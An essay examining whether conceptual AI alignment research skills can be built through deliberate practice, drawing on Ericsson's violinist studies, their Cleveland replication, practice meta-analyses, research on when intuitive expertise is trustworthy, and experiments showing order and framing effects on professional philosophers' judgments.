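# Can conceptual alignment skills be trained by deliberate practice?

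## What conceptual alignment work is, and what deliberate practice requires

Deliberate practice is repeated work on tasks designed, usually by a teacher, to improve a specific part of one learner's performance, with feedback and correction after each attempt. Psychologists first described it among violinists at a music academy, and researchers have since studied it in chess, sport, teaching and other occupations. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including future systems that may be far more capable than their makers. Some alignment work consists of experiments on existing models. Conceptual alignment work involves deciding what the problem is, deciding what words like "goal" should mean, and judging arguments about agents that nobody has built yet.

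Training the way a pianist does requires what psychologists call a feedback loop, the cycle of making an attempt, learning how good it was, and adjusting. A pianist hears a wrong note immediately, but a researcher doing conceptual alignment work may wait months to learn whether an idea was worth having. Often nobody can say what the researcher should have done, even afterwards, so the loop is sometimes never completed.

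One way around this is to practise the parts of research separately. Textbook problems, for instance, come with answers that people can check right away. But a part can have quick answers and still contribute too little to real research to be worth the time, so the choice of parts matters a lot.

### Conceptual questions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if people can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments, even though there is no accessible true answer to check against and no widely accepted method of settling it. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a given chemical causes cancer is not. Difficulty alone does not make a question conceptual. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, has been unsolved for more than a century and a half, but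 it is not conceptual because mathematicians have agreed throughout on what would count as a proof.

Many topics involve both kinds of question. In voting theory, researchers can prove whether a set of axioms contradicts itself, but whether those axioms capture what people mean by "fair" is a conceptual question. The same is true of alignment, where a researcher can prove a theorem about a formal definition of "an AI that accepts correction" and still have chosen a definition that misses what anyone wanted.

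In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "conceptual alignment research" to mean alignment research that can't be evaluated with experiments or formal methods. Philosophy is only part of this research, as he points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

Alignment involves so much conceptual work because nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as the model's honesty, and whether a given stand-in is the right one is itself a conceptual question. The paper calls such work "fuzzy", meaning that it has no clear criteria of evaluation and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. These flaws are worrying because practice can average out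 random mistakes but not systematic ones.

### Framing and deconfusion

Problem framing means deciding what the question is, which concepts to state it in, and what would count as an answer. A related term, deconfusion, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on the theory of alignment. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's Nate Soares describes deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

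His example is infinity. A ten-year-old hears that eight plus infinity is still infinity, subtracts infinity from both sides, and gets eight equals zero. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were not much better off. The solution, mostly due to Georg Cantor, was to replace "how big is infinity?" with a question that has an answer, which is whether the members of two collections can be paired off with nothing left over. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers from 1 upward, we can pair the new objects with 1 to 8 and each old number *n* with *n* + 8. Nothing is left over, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original, and in that sense eight plus infinity is infinity. The child's mistake was to assume that infinity minus infinity has a single value. Removing all the whole numbers from the original collection leaves nothing, but removing only those above eight, an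 equally large collection, leaves eight numbers.

Soares finds this hopeful. At twenty he could think clearly about infinity without being Cantor, because one person can pass deconfusion on to another. But he received the result of Cantor's work, and it is much less settled whether anyone can pass on the ability to produce such repairs.

Many questions in alignment are still confused in the way questions about infinity were before Cantor. For example, chess and Go programs reason about a board, and some dangers seem to arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", but it is unclear what that phrase means. It cannot mean that the system contains a literal copy of reality, since ancient humans reasoned well enough without knowing that physical equations existed. It might mean that the system builds a small model of everything, but Soares asks why a hunter-gatherer's muddled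 picture of a forest full of spirits should count as such a model when a chessboard does not. He suspects that all of these questions, including his own, are confused.

### Five component skills

The work breaks down into at least five skills, and someone could be good at one and poor at another.

The first skill is noticing a confusion. Soares reports that if someone pressed him to explain "optimization", he would have to choose his words carefully to avoid talking nonsense, and he takes this as a sign that he is still confused. Noticing requires treating that discomfort as information instead of covering it up with fluent talk. The next skill is turning the discomfort into a question that an argument, a proof or an experiment could help answer.

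Producing counterexamples is more concrete. Suppose someone claims that a system shaped by heavy selection for some target will end up wanting that target. Humans are a counterexample, because evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet we invented birth control. Others can check a good counterexample in minutes, however long it took to find.

Judging an argument means saying how much a consideration counts, given what people have already said. Cooper and colleagues think this is easier than judging conclusions, and they give a persuasive example. Nobody can settle whether utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good, is correct. But if a utilitarian has restricted the claim to finite worlds, an objection about infinite amounts of good becomes nearly irrelevant, and both sides can see that. Cooper and colleagues admit that their view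 is hard to justify in theory. The indirect evidence is that opposing camps in philosophy often agree on which arguments matter, even though their debates rarely end.

The last skill is choosing what to work on, which has the slowest feedback loop. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a deconfusion project that Soares mentored. One participant worked on a set of directions on and off for a few months without much progress, went back for advice, and only then learned that Soares had never been very excited about them. Feedback from the world on whether the directions mattered would have taken even longer than this feedback from a mentor.

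### Ericsson's definition

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues introduced deliberate practice in 1993, and popular versions have since applied the term to almost any hard work. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) restates the original meaning as four criteria. First, a well-qualified teacher who knows proven practice techniques trains the learner individually. Second, the teacher can convey the goal, and the learner can hold it in mind while practising. Third, the activity gives immediate feedback on each attempt. Fourth, the learner can try repeatedly, coming closer to the goal each time.

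Learning an instrument shows how the criteria fit together. The student sees the teacher for perhaps an hour a week and practises alone on the other days. Practising alone is useful because the student has a mental representation of how the piece should sound, compares it with what they just played, and tries to correct the difference on the next attempt. At the next lesson, the teacher checks the result and sharpens the representation. The weekly lessons therefore train the ear that the student uses to correct themselves within seconds when alone. A student of conceptual work would need a similar internal sense of what a well-framed question is like before practising alone could do much good.

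Purposeful practice is focused practice with goals and feedback, but without an established training method or a teacher who knows it. An example is a chess player studying positions alone from books. Ericsson thought it was probably less effective than study under a skilled teacher. The chess evidence for this is somewhat thin. In one sample, coached players had higher ratings, but they also studied more on their own, and coaching made no separate difference to their ratings. Naive practice ranks below purposeful practice, and in a profession it means doing the job as demands arrive.

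The distinctions matter because other activities are easily mistaken for deliberate practice. One research team asked schoolteachers which of their activities were effortful and relevant to improvement, and the resulting list included preparing classroom materials. Ericsson and Harwell object that nobody had measured how well the teachers taught, or set them specific goals with matching practice tasks. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) documents inconsistencies in how Ericsson and his colleagues themselves defined the term over the years. Researchers also disagree about how strongly practice predicts skill, among the violinists or anyone else.

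### When experience produces skill

Ericsson studied what good training looks like, while other researchers have studied when experience teaches anything at all. Kahneman and Klein (2009) took up this second question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein had spent his studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly did not. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a real chance to learn them, through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

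Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both requirements. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers took them through specific incidents to identify the cues they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and turned these cues into a training programme for new nurses. This is an encouraging precedent for teaching tacit skills, but the nurses' hunches could be checked against the symptoms the infants later showed. Stock pickers fail the regularity requirement, since a reliable public cue to a share's future price would already have moved the price. Long-range political forecasters also fail it.

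Much of conceptual research is slow argument, but quick intuitions guide it, such as the sense that a definition is off or that a direction is promising.

The two requirements come with a warning that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each one. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Confidence tends to depend on how coherent the information is, regardless of its quality. This is a problem for deconfusion, whose whole aim is to make ideas coherent. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an astrologer whose reasoning about the stars and human behaviour is consistent and even eloquent but has no connection to what happens. MIRI concedes a similar problem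 with its own work, saying that others must for now judge its deconfusion mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) proposes that competence requires a suitable task, which earlier researchers had neglected, as well as knowledge, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills and good decision strategies. Shanteau found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, mathematicians and livestock judges, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Favourable tasks tend to be repetitive and predictable, to concern things more than behaviour, to stay the same while the expert works, and to allow feedback and objective analysis. Unfavourable tasks tend to be unique and to leave experts disagreeing even about what they are observing. Because these features usually occur together,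 the comparison doesn't show which of them matters most.

Conceptual alignment work does not fit neatly on either side. A written argument does not change while someone studies it, but its subject is the behaviour of systems that do not exist, and the experts disagree. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and Kahneman and Klein believe this is normal for professionals. If so, it is slightly confused to ask whether "alignment researchers" have expertise, and the five skills need separate answers.

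### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind when its feedback is prompt and accurate, and wicked when feedback is missing, late or misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells his example of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were plain. He felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and carried the infection on his hands from one patient to the next. His predictions kept coming true, which strengthened his mistaken belief that he could detect the disease early.

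They explain such cases by separating the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only by random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. A manager who hires on test scores never sees how the rejected candidates would have done, so the manager's experience leaves out part of the setting where the lesson applies. A researcher who drops an idea because a mentor disliked it likewise never sees how the idea would have turned out. The gap between present and future AI looks worse, because researchers can't learn from any of the systems they most want to reason about.

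Learning environments can be more or less wicked, and people can sometimes make them less so. Hogarth and Soyer gave participants probability problems that people usually get wrong and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. The participants' judgements became quite accurate. A simulation like that works because its designer knows the true probabilities. A mentor who sets a conceptual question has no known answer on which to base feedback, so they must offer proxy feedback, a quick substitute for the real outcome, such as a rating of an idea that would take months to test.

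### Six conditions

Ericsson's criteria and the research on learning environments overlap, and together they give six conditions that a training scheme for conceptual skill would have to meet. Three terms from measurement make them easier to state. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Transfer is improvement on a task other than the one practised.

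| Condition | What would meet it | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| A repeatable task | Learners can attempt the same task, or close variants of it, many times | Each problem takes months and resembles no other |
| A standard of performance | An outcome, or judges who agree with one another, can separate better attempts from worse | Judges rank the same attempts in unrelated orders, or go by reputation |
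| Prompt feedback | The verdict arrives while the learner remembers the reasoning and can try again | The verdict arrives a year later, or never |
| Accurate feedback | Verdicts track real quality, with errors that are small or random | Verdicts reward something else, such as fluent prose or agreement with the mentor |
| A known training method | A teacher can diagnose a weakness and set an exercise that has fixed it in others | Learners invent exercises that nobody has tested |
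| Transfer to the real work | People who improve at the exercise go on to do better research | People improve at the exercise and at nothing else |

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse. Judges with similar training and taste may agree almost perfectly and all be wrong, in which case their judgments have high reliability but low validity. Agreement is much easier to measure than correctness, so a training scheme evaluated by agreement can look better than it is.

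A training scheme that meets the other five conditions can still achieve nothing if it fails the sixth. Larrick and Feiler report little transfer of expertise between domains; for example, a chess player's skill at escaping checkmate doesn't help with detecting fraud. An exercise for alignment researchers would presumably be closer to their work than chess is to fraud detection, but a trainer has to test how close it needs to be.

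### Speed, noise and richness

The quality of feedback depends on at least three properties, which can vary separately. Speed is how soon the information arrives. Noise is how much it scatters around the truth. Richness is how much the learner can work out from it about what to change.

The typhoid physician's feedback was fast and had hardly any scatter, but it was worthless because it was biased, meaning that it was wrong by a constant amount in one direction. Whether more practice helps depends on whether the error in the feedback is bias or noise. Suppose a mentor's rating of an idea equals its true quality plus a fixed bias *b* plus a random error of typical size *s*. The average of *n* independent ratings has a random error of about *s*/√*n*. If *s* is 2 points on a ten-point scale, averaging sixteen ratings reduces the random error to half a point. If *b* is 2 points because the raters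 all favour confident writing, the bias stays at 2 points however many ratings are averaged.

This is also why it can be sensible to accept worse feedback in order to get it faster. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* recommends exercises whose feedback is worse than the result of carrying out an idea but orders of magnitude more plentiful. This makes sense if the feedback is worse mostly because of noise rather than bias, but a learner may have no way of telling which while doing the exercise.

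Feedback also varies in richness, meaning how much it tells the learner. A weather forecaster learns within a day only whether it rained, yet Larrick and Feiler report that forecasters are very well calibrated. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They can learn from so little information because they get feedback daily for years and weather follows stable patterns. A conceptual researcher who gets a handful of verdicts a year needs each one to be much more informative. Even a plain score is hard to use. *Learning to make decisions* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1989) notes that feedback often mixes information about how a task works with information about how well the person did. Three out of ten might mean that the argument was careless or that the question was badly framed. A mentor who points out that the second premise assumes the AI has a single fixed goal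 gives the learner something specific to fix. But if the mentor is wrong about that premise, the comment will mislead the learner more than the score alone would have.

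## Violinists in Berlin: how strong the link between practice and skill is

The best-known evidence that practice meeting the six conditions makes people better comes from a study of thirty violin students in West Berlin. Psychologists have argued ever since about how much practice explains differences in skill, and about what should count as practice.

### The Berlin study

In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to name violin students who might have careers as international soloists. Ten of the fourteen nominees took part and formed the "best" group. Ten "good" violinists came from the same department, and ten more came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly produced teachers. The researchers matched the groups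 for age and sex. The students were 23 on average, and all had played for at least ten years.

Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. The researchers chose practice alone because 27 of the 30 students rated it the most useful activity for improving, and because students can do as much of it as they like without a teacher or an audience. They then multiplied each weekly estimate by the number of weeks in a year and added up the years to get each student's total hours.

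By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good violinists for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras recalled 7,336 hours by the same age, nearly as many as the best students. Ericsson and colleagues called this a "complete correspondence" between skill and practice. They argued that much of what people take for innate talent results from at least ten years of intense practice.

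Because these totals depend on memory, each student also kept a diary for a week. The students' estimates of their current practice were about five hours a week too high, apparently because they gave the amount they aimed for. But the estimates correlated well with the diaries (0.74), and all three groups exaggerated by about the same amount. This is decent support for the estimates of recent practice, but much weaker support for what a 23-year-old remembers about being nine. The diaries also showed that the best and the good violinists both practised about 24 hours that week, compared with 9 for the future teachers. So the claim that practice separates the best from the good depends entirely on the students' memories of earlier years.

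By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice, which the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned into the "10,000-hour rule". Ericsson and Harwell reject the rule, saying that there is no magic number and that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

### The replication in Cleveland

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violin students in Cleveland. They worried that the original interviews might have been biased. The Berlin students knew the study's purpose before they estimated how much they had practised, and the interviewers may have known which group each student was in. An interviewer who expects the best students to have practised most can unintentionally influence their answers. In Cleveland, the interviewers did not know which group each student was in,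 and the students did not know there were groups. Macnamara and Maitra also published their analysis plan in advance and asked separately about practice that a teacher had designed.

| Average hours by age 18 | Best | Good | Less accomplished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, practice alone | 7,410 | 5,301 | 3,420 |
| Cleveland, practice alone | 8,224 | 9,844 | 4,558 |
| Cleveland, teacher-designed practice | 6,251 | 6,821 | 2,799 |

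The least accomplished group had again practised much less than the others, but this time the best violinists averaged 1,600 hours less than the good ones. Most of the best violinists had practised less than the good group's average. The difference could easily be chance, because there were only 13 students in each group and the good violinists' totals ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 21,000.

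Macnamara and Maitra suggest that interviewer bias or chance may have produced the ordering in Berlin. The Cleveland students may also have been better players, and practice may matter less near the top. The best group in Cleveland averaged 13 successful competition entries, against 3 in Berlin. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. There is clearly better evidence that practice separates strong players from weaker ones than that it separates the best from the strong.

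### What "variance explained" means

Researchers usually summarise such results as the percentage of variance in performance that practice explains. Suppose four students have practised for 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hours and score 4, 2, 8 and 6 in an exam. Their average score is 5, and the squared distances from that average are 1, 9, 9 and 1. These add up to 20, which measures how much the scores vary. The straight line that best predicts the scores from the hours gives 3.2, 4.4, 5.6 and 6.8, and the squared distances between these predictions and the real scores add up to 12.8. That is 36% less than 20, so practice explains 36% of the variance. The correlation is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

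This is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but the student with 2,000 hours did worse than the one with 1,000, and the student with 3,000 did better than the one with 4,000.

The percentage describes differences between people, and it can be low even when practice is essential. If all four students had practised for 3,000 hours, their hours would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could have played well without practising. Hambrick and colleagues, who are among Ericsson's main critics, stress this distinction. They accept that training can greatly improve a person's performance, and cite an early experiment of Ericsson's in which a student went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of practice. But they dispute how much of the difference between people comes from practice.

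Macnamara and Maitra found that practice alone explained 26% of the variance in skill in Cleveland, and they put the Berlin figure at 48%. Some of the drop may be due to the method, because the Berlin figure comes from comparing the future teachers with everyone else, while the Cleveland figure comes from comparing all three groups.

### Eighty-eight studies

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) pooled 157 results from 88 studies covering 11,135 people. Overall, practice explained 12% of the variance in performance. A *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) corrected this to 14% and changed the figures for each area by only one or two percentage points.

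| Area | Results pooled in 2014 | People | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |

The figure for professions is based on just seven results, from computer programmers, military pilots, soccer referees and insurance sellers, so it is less discouraging for anyone hoping to train researchers than it looks. The education studies mostly compared university students' study hours with their grades.

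Macnamara et al. also sorted the activities by how predictable they are, meaning how much the situation can change while a person is planning and acting, and how many actions are possible. Running is highly predictable, fencing is in the middle, and handling an emergency in an aircraft is unpredictable. They expected practice to matter more in predictable activities, and it did. In the 2014 version, it explained 24% of the variance at high predictability, 12% at medium and 4% at low. The corresponding correlations are 0.49, 0.35 and 0.21. These are 0.14 apart, which is the slope of the trend the researchers fitted, so the percentages seem to come from that trend, and the 4% is probably not a separate average for unpredictable activities.

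The 4% group is a poor comparison for conceptual alignment work. A failing aircraft keeps changing while the pilot thinks, but a written argument does not, although the range of possible replies to it is almost unlimited. The measure also leaves out the quality of feedback, which is the main worry about conceptual work. A pilot who mishandles an emergency in a simulator finds out within minutes. The trend does fit the milder worry that repetition teaches less when the next problem looks little like the last one.

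### Remembered hours and cause

All of these figures are correlations between people's skill and how much they have practised, usually as they remember it. Macnamara et al. left out experiments that trained some people and compared them with others, so the pooled data don't directly show what happens when someone practises more.

Practice and skill would be correlated if practice produced skill, but also if early skill led to practice. A child who picks up the violin quickly gets more praise and has more reason to keep going. The psychologist Robert Sternberg suggested in the 1990s that practice may be a stand-in for ability because "we stop doing what we do not do well". Parents can strengthen the effect. Ericsson and colleagues described families who spent most of their free time driving a child to lessons, or even moved house, typically for the one child they considered special. The researchers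 acknowledged that their violin study showed only that practice and performance were related, and that they had not designed it to test whether talented people practise more.

Successful soloists may also remember practicing more as children than they did. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past, 12% in those that used questionnaires, and only 5% in those that logged practice as it happened. The comparison is rough because these studies differed in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if memory inflated the link.

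### The dispute over what counts as practice

Ericsson and Harwell object that most of the pooled studies never measured deliberate practice. Macnamara et al. had counted any structured activity meant to improve performance, and some of their choices are hard to defend. One study of nursing students counted hours at lectures and seminars. Another, of athletes, included hours watching their sport on television. State-level athletes did this nearly twice as much as international athletes, who had received eight times as much individual coaching, but the analysis combined all these activities.

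Ericsson and Harwell kept a result only if the study measured reliably superior performance, the practice aimed to improve that same performance, and people practised alone or under individual supervision. Only 14 of the 157 results met all three criteria. In these, practice explained 29% of the variance, about twice the original figure. They then corrected for measurement error, since noisy measures make a correlation look weaker than it is. The correction divides the variance explained by the reliability of each measure. They assumed a reliability of 0.6 for remembered practice and 0.8 for performance, and 0.29 divided by 0.6 × 0.8 is roughly 0.6. They published 61%, calculated from unrounded values.

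That number depends heavily on the assumed reliability of 0.6. Hambrick and colleagues, who also ran the 2014 analysis, point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher. With 0.8 for both measures, the number falls to 46%. Ericsson and Harwell's reason for the lower value is that people probably remember practice from fifteen or twenty years ago much less reliably than last year's.

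The stricter criteria also made less difference in some areas than they did overall. For games, the results that met the criteria have an average correlation of 0.50, so practice explains 25% of the variance, almost the same as in the analysis being criticised. The overall rise comes from higher figures for music (three results) and sports (five results), and from the exclusion of nearly all the results for education and professions.

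A more awkward problem for the defence is that Ericsson's standard for deliberate practice kept changing. In 2014, he rejected 87 of the 88 pooled studies, largely because no teacher had supervised most of the practice. He rejected his own studies of darts players and spelling-bee contestants, although he had previously cited both as evidence for deliberate practice. In 2019, he and Harwell classed eight results as deliberate practice, seven of them from studies he had rejected in 2014. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), Ericsson replied that the five criteria had always been the same and that his critics had misread the concept. But even the Berlin researchers asked students about all the time they practised alone, whoever had designed the practice. Macnamara and Maitra could find no study that counted only practice designed by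 a teacher.

In the Cleveland study, teacher-guided practice explained 23% of the variance, no more than practice alone did. In Ericsson and Harwell's own data, the correlation with performance was 0.56 for deliberate practice and 0.51 for purposeful practice, which has no teacher guiding it, and the difference was well within chance. Ericsson was right that lectures and television don't belong in the data, but these results give little support to his claim that teacher-guided practice is the best kind.

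Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) defend the theory differently in *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size*. They think practice must fit the individual, with or without a teacher, and that the pooled studies mostly didn't measure this. They asked 178 chess players how many hours they spent on serious practice and how strongly they agreed that they received high-quality, individualised training, then looked at how much each player's rating had changed over a year. The effect of practice on improvement was more than three times as large among players with highly individualised training as among players with an average amount.

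Measuring improvement over a year is better than comparing lifetime totals because it accounts for how good the players already were. But the players reported their own ratings, and a single question covered both how individualized the training was and how good it was. Players who find good training may also be more ambitious or learn faster. The result is a reason to take individual diagnosis seriously, but it needs experimental support.

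### What a stricter definition means for conceptual work

Ericsson and Harwell defend deliberate practice in chess and music by setting requirements that conceptual alignment work would struggle to meet. They want objective measures where possible, and they distrust ratings by a single coach because nobody can tell how reliable or valid they are. A mentor's verdict on a research idea is that sort of rating. Their definition also requires a teacher who knows methods that have worked for others, and someone would first have to develop such methods for conceptual work. Deliberate practice may therefore be unavailable to alignment researchers even if it is as powerful as its defenders say.

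Purposeful practice is easier to arrange, and the small gap between 0.56 and 0.51 makes it look like a good substitute in games, music and sports, the source of almost all the data. A chess player studying alone can check a move against a master's game, and a darts player can see where the dart landed. Someone practising alone on a conceptual question has no such check, and may just get more fluent at a mistake. A teacher could therefore matter much more in conceptual work than in those fields, provided the teacher's judgement is sound.

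Debatin and colleagues' version of the defence is more encouraging, because training can start without a large body of proven methods. A mentor can notice that someone keeps skipping the same step in their reasoning and set them exercises on it, provided the mentor diagnoses the problem correctly.

### What the low figure for professions licenses

The 1% figure for professions may mean that practice does little for skill in that kind of work. It may also mean that hardly anyone in those jobs has practised properly, so the studies compared people who had done more or less of something that doesn't help. The soccer referees are an example of the second explanation. The researchers who studied them remarked that most of the referees' practice hours had little to do with making accurate calls. Those hours would explain almost none of the difference in accuracy between referees, even if a better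 exercise would have helped all of them.

None of Ericsson and Harwell's 14 results came from a profession, so stricter criteria don't settle the question. The low figure is therefore weak evidence against training conceptual researchers, and the violinists are equally weak evidence for it. Telling the two explanations apart would require giving proper practice to some members of a profession and comparing them with colleagues who don't get it.

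## Professional philosophers: experience without settled answers

Philosophy is probably the profession closest to conceptual alignment research. Philosophers spend decades on questions about knowledge, free will and right action, and their colleagues constantly criticise their arguments, but they never find out whether their answers were right. If experience and argument alone could build conceptual skill, philosophers should have it.

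Most of the research concerns one narrow skill, judging imagined cases. Many philosophers had taken knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged that view in 1963. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job and, without realising it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and justified, but most philosophers feel that it wasn't knowledge. A quick judgment like this about a case is called an intuition, and Gettier's objection works only if the intuition is sound.

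### The expertise defence

In the early 2000s, some philosophers began using surveys to test whether such intuitions are reliable. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann) recounts that people's verdicts seemed to vary with things that should be irrelevant, such as their cultural background or the order in which they read the cases. The most popular response, the expertise defence, was that trained philosophers would do better than the participants, nearly all of whom were laypeople, much as mathematicians do better than laypeople at mathematics.

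Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, replied that this is an empirical claim and needs evidence. They considered whether better concepts, a command of established theories, or a general knack for thinking about hypothetical situations might protect philosophers from the mistakes laypeople make, and found no good reason to think that any of them does.

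Their main worry was feedback. Bach's *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status* quotes passages in which they contrast philosophy with weather forecasting, livestock judging and chess, where trainees see a huge number of cases "with clear verdicts swiftly realized". This is close to Kahneman and Klein's requirement of rapid, unequivocal feedback. A nurse who suspects that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon finds out whether the suspicion was right, but nobody can look up what knowledge really is. Steve Clarke later drew the stronger conclusion from the same comparison that philosophers very probably haven't developed accurate intuitions at all. The weaker conclusion seems safer to me, since a lack of feedback removes one reason to trust an intuition without showing that it is wrong.

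### Testing philosophers directly

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics moral scenarios in different orders. Some scenarios contrasted harming someone with failing to help them. Others involved luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills someone. The order influenced all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

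The order of the scenarios also seemed to influence the principles philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had just read the scenarios in one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read them in the other order.

In a later and larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They chose famous scenarios to give the philosophers every chance to anticipate the trick.

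In the Switch scenario, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. Every participant rated Switch and either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with a midpoint of 4. Participants gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, so the average judgment of the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad.

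The researchers also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", but the numbers were equivalent.

| Judgment | Group | First version | Second version |
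|---|---|---|---|
| Rated Push and Switch the same | All participants | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | All participants | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Rated their two boxcar scenarios the same | Professors specialising in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Rated their two boxcar scenarios the same | Other philosophers | 42% (Switch first) | 52% (Switch second) |
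| Chose the gamble | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Chose the gamble | Other academics | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

The ethics specialists look worse than their colleagues, but there were only 99 of them, so the difference could be chance. Philosophers who said they knew the scenarios, had expertise on them or already held stable views did no better than the rest. The study had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between philosophers and other academics, so its failure to find one is evidence against such a difference.

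Half the participants also received instructions to reflect on arguments for both sides and on other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others. Reflection changed their views, since 39% of them rated the two boxcar scenarios the same, compared with 54% of the others. But order and wording influenced them just as much as they influenced the others.

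These results show that many people would have given a different verdict for a reason they would not themselves accept, and a career in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. The results don't establish which verdicts are correct. One objection is that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", which would make the wording relevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts on these puzzles presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact.

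The effect of order on philosophers' endorsement of principles is less secure. In 2015, they endorsed the doctrine of double effect at almost the same rate in either order (59% and 62%). Some related findings are also doubtful, such as other researchers' report that a clean smell in the room changed philosophers' moral judgments. That would be a priming effect, and Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, distinguishes priming effects from the effects of wording, which have held up.

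The experiments also captured only a minute or two of thought about each case, whereas a philosopher writing a paper has months, and colleagues who will suggest difficult variants of the case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a classic paper on these cases, would not change her mind because of the order in which she saw them. But a conceptual researcher who decides in a few minutes that a definition feels wrong relies on the kind of judgment the experiments tested.

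### What philosophers may be better at

Timothy Williamson, a defender of traditional philosophical methods, replied to Weinberg and colleagues that they had misplaced the burden of proof. Everyone accepts that training improves some philosophical skills, such as close reading and informal argument. Critics had no evidence that it does less for thought experiments, so he saw no reason to single those out for distrust. His reply was reasonable in 2011, but the 2015 experiment has since provided some of that evidence. Whoever is right about the burden of proof in philosophy, a mentor who wants months of a trainee's time needs positive evidence that the training works.

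Bach argues that someone can be easily swayed and still be an expert. Chess masters who have just seen an unrelated problem often abandon the correct solution to the next one, yet they understand chess far better than novices do. This is a good point, but we know chess masters are better because they win. Philosophers have no equivalent of winning, so we need some other evidence of their expertise.

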